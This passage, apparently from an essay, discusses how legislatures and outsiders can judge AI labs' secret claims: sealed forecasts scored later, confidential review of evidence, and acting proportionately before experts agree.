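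Past claims can help outsiders judge insiders' expertise once the facts become public. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse in 2130. Few people today could predict it, but anyone who watches the sky that day will see whether the astronomers were right. The secret American estimates of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s do badly on this test. A lab could build a better record by giving sealed, dated forecasts to an independent organisation, which would open them a year later and publish the score. The lab would have to submit all its forecasts, since otherwise it could reveal only the successful ones.

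A claim that rests on secret evidence can be worth investigating before anyone has good reason to believe it. A legislature can ask to see the evidence in confidence, as Liam Byrne did with METR's report, or appoint someone it trusts to examine it. If the lab refuses even that, the legislature should consider whether the lab's reason for secrecy still applies to a reader who would keep the material private.

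Governments can't always wait for the result. Collins and Evans point out that politicians often have to decide before scientists agree. A minister who thinks a secret warning has a one-in-four chance of being right could reasonably hire inspectors and draft emergency powers, because these cost little if the warning is wrong. The minister would need much better evidence before promising one company twenty years of subsidised electricity.
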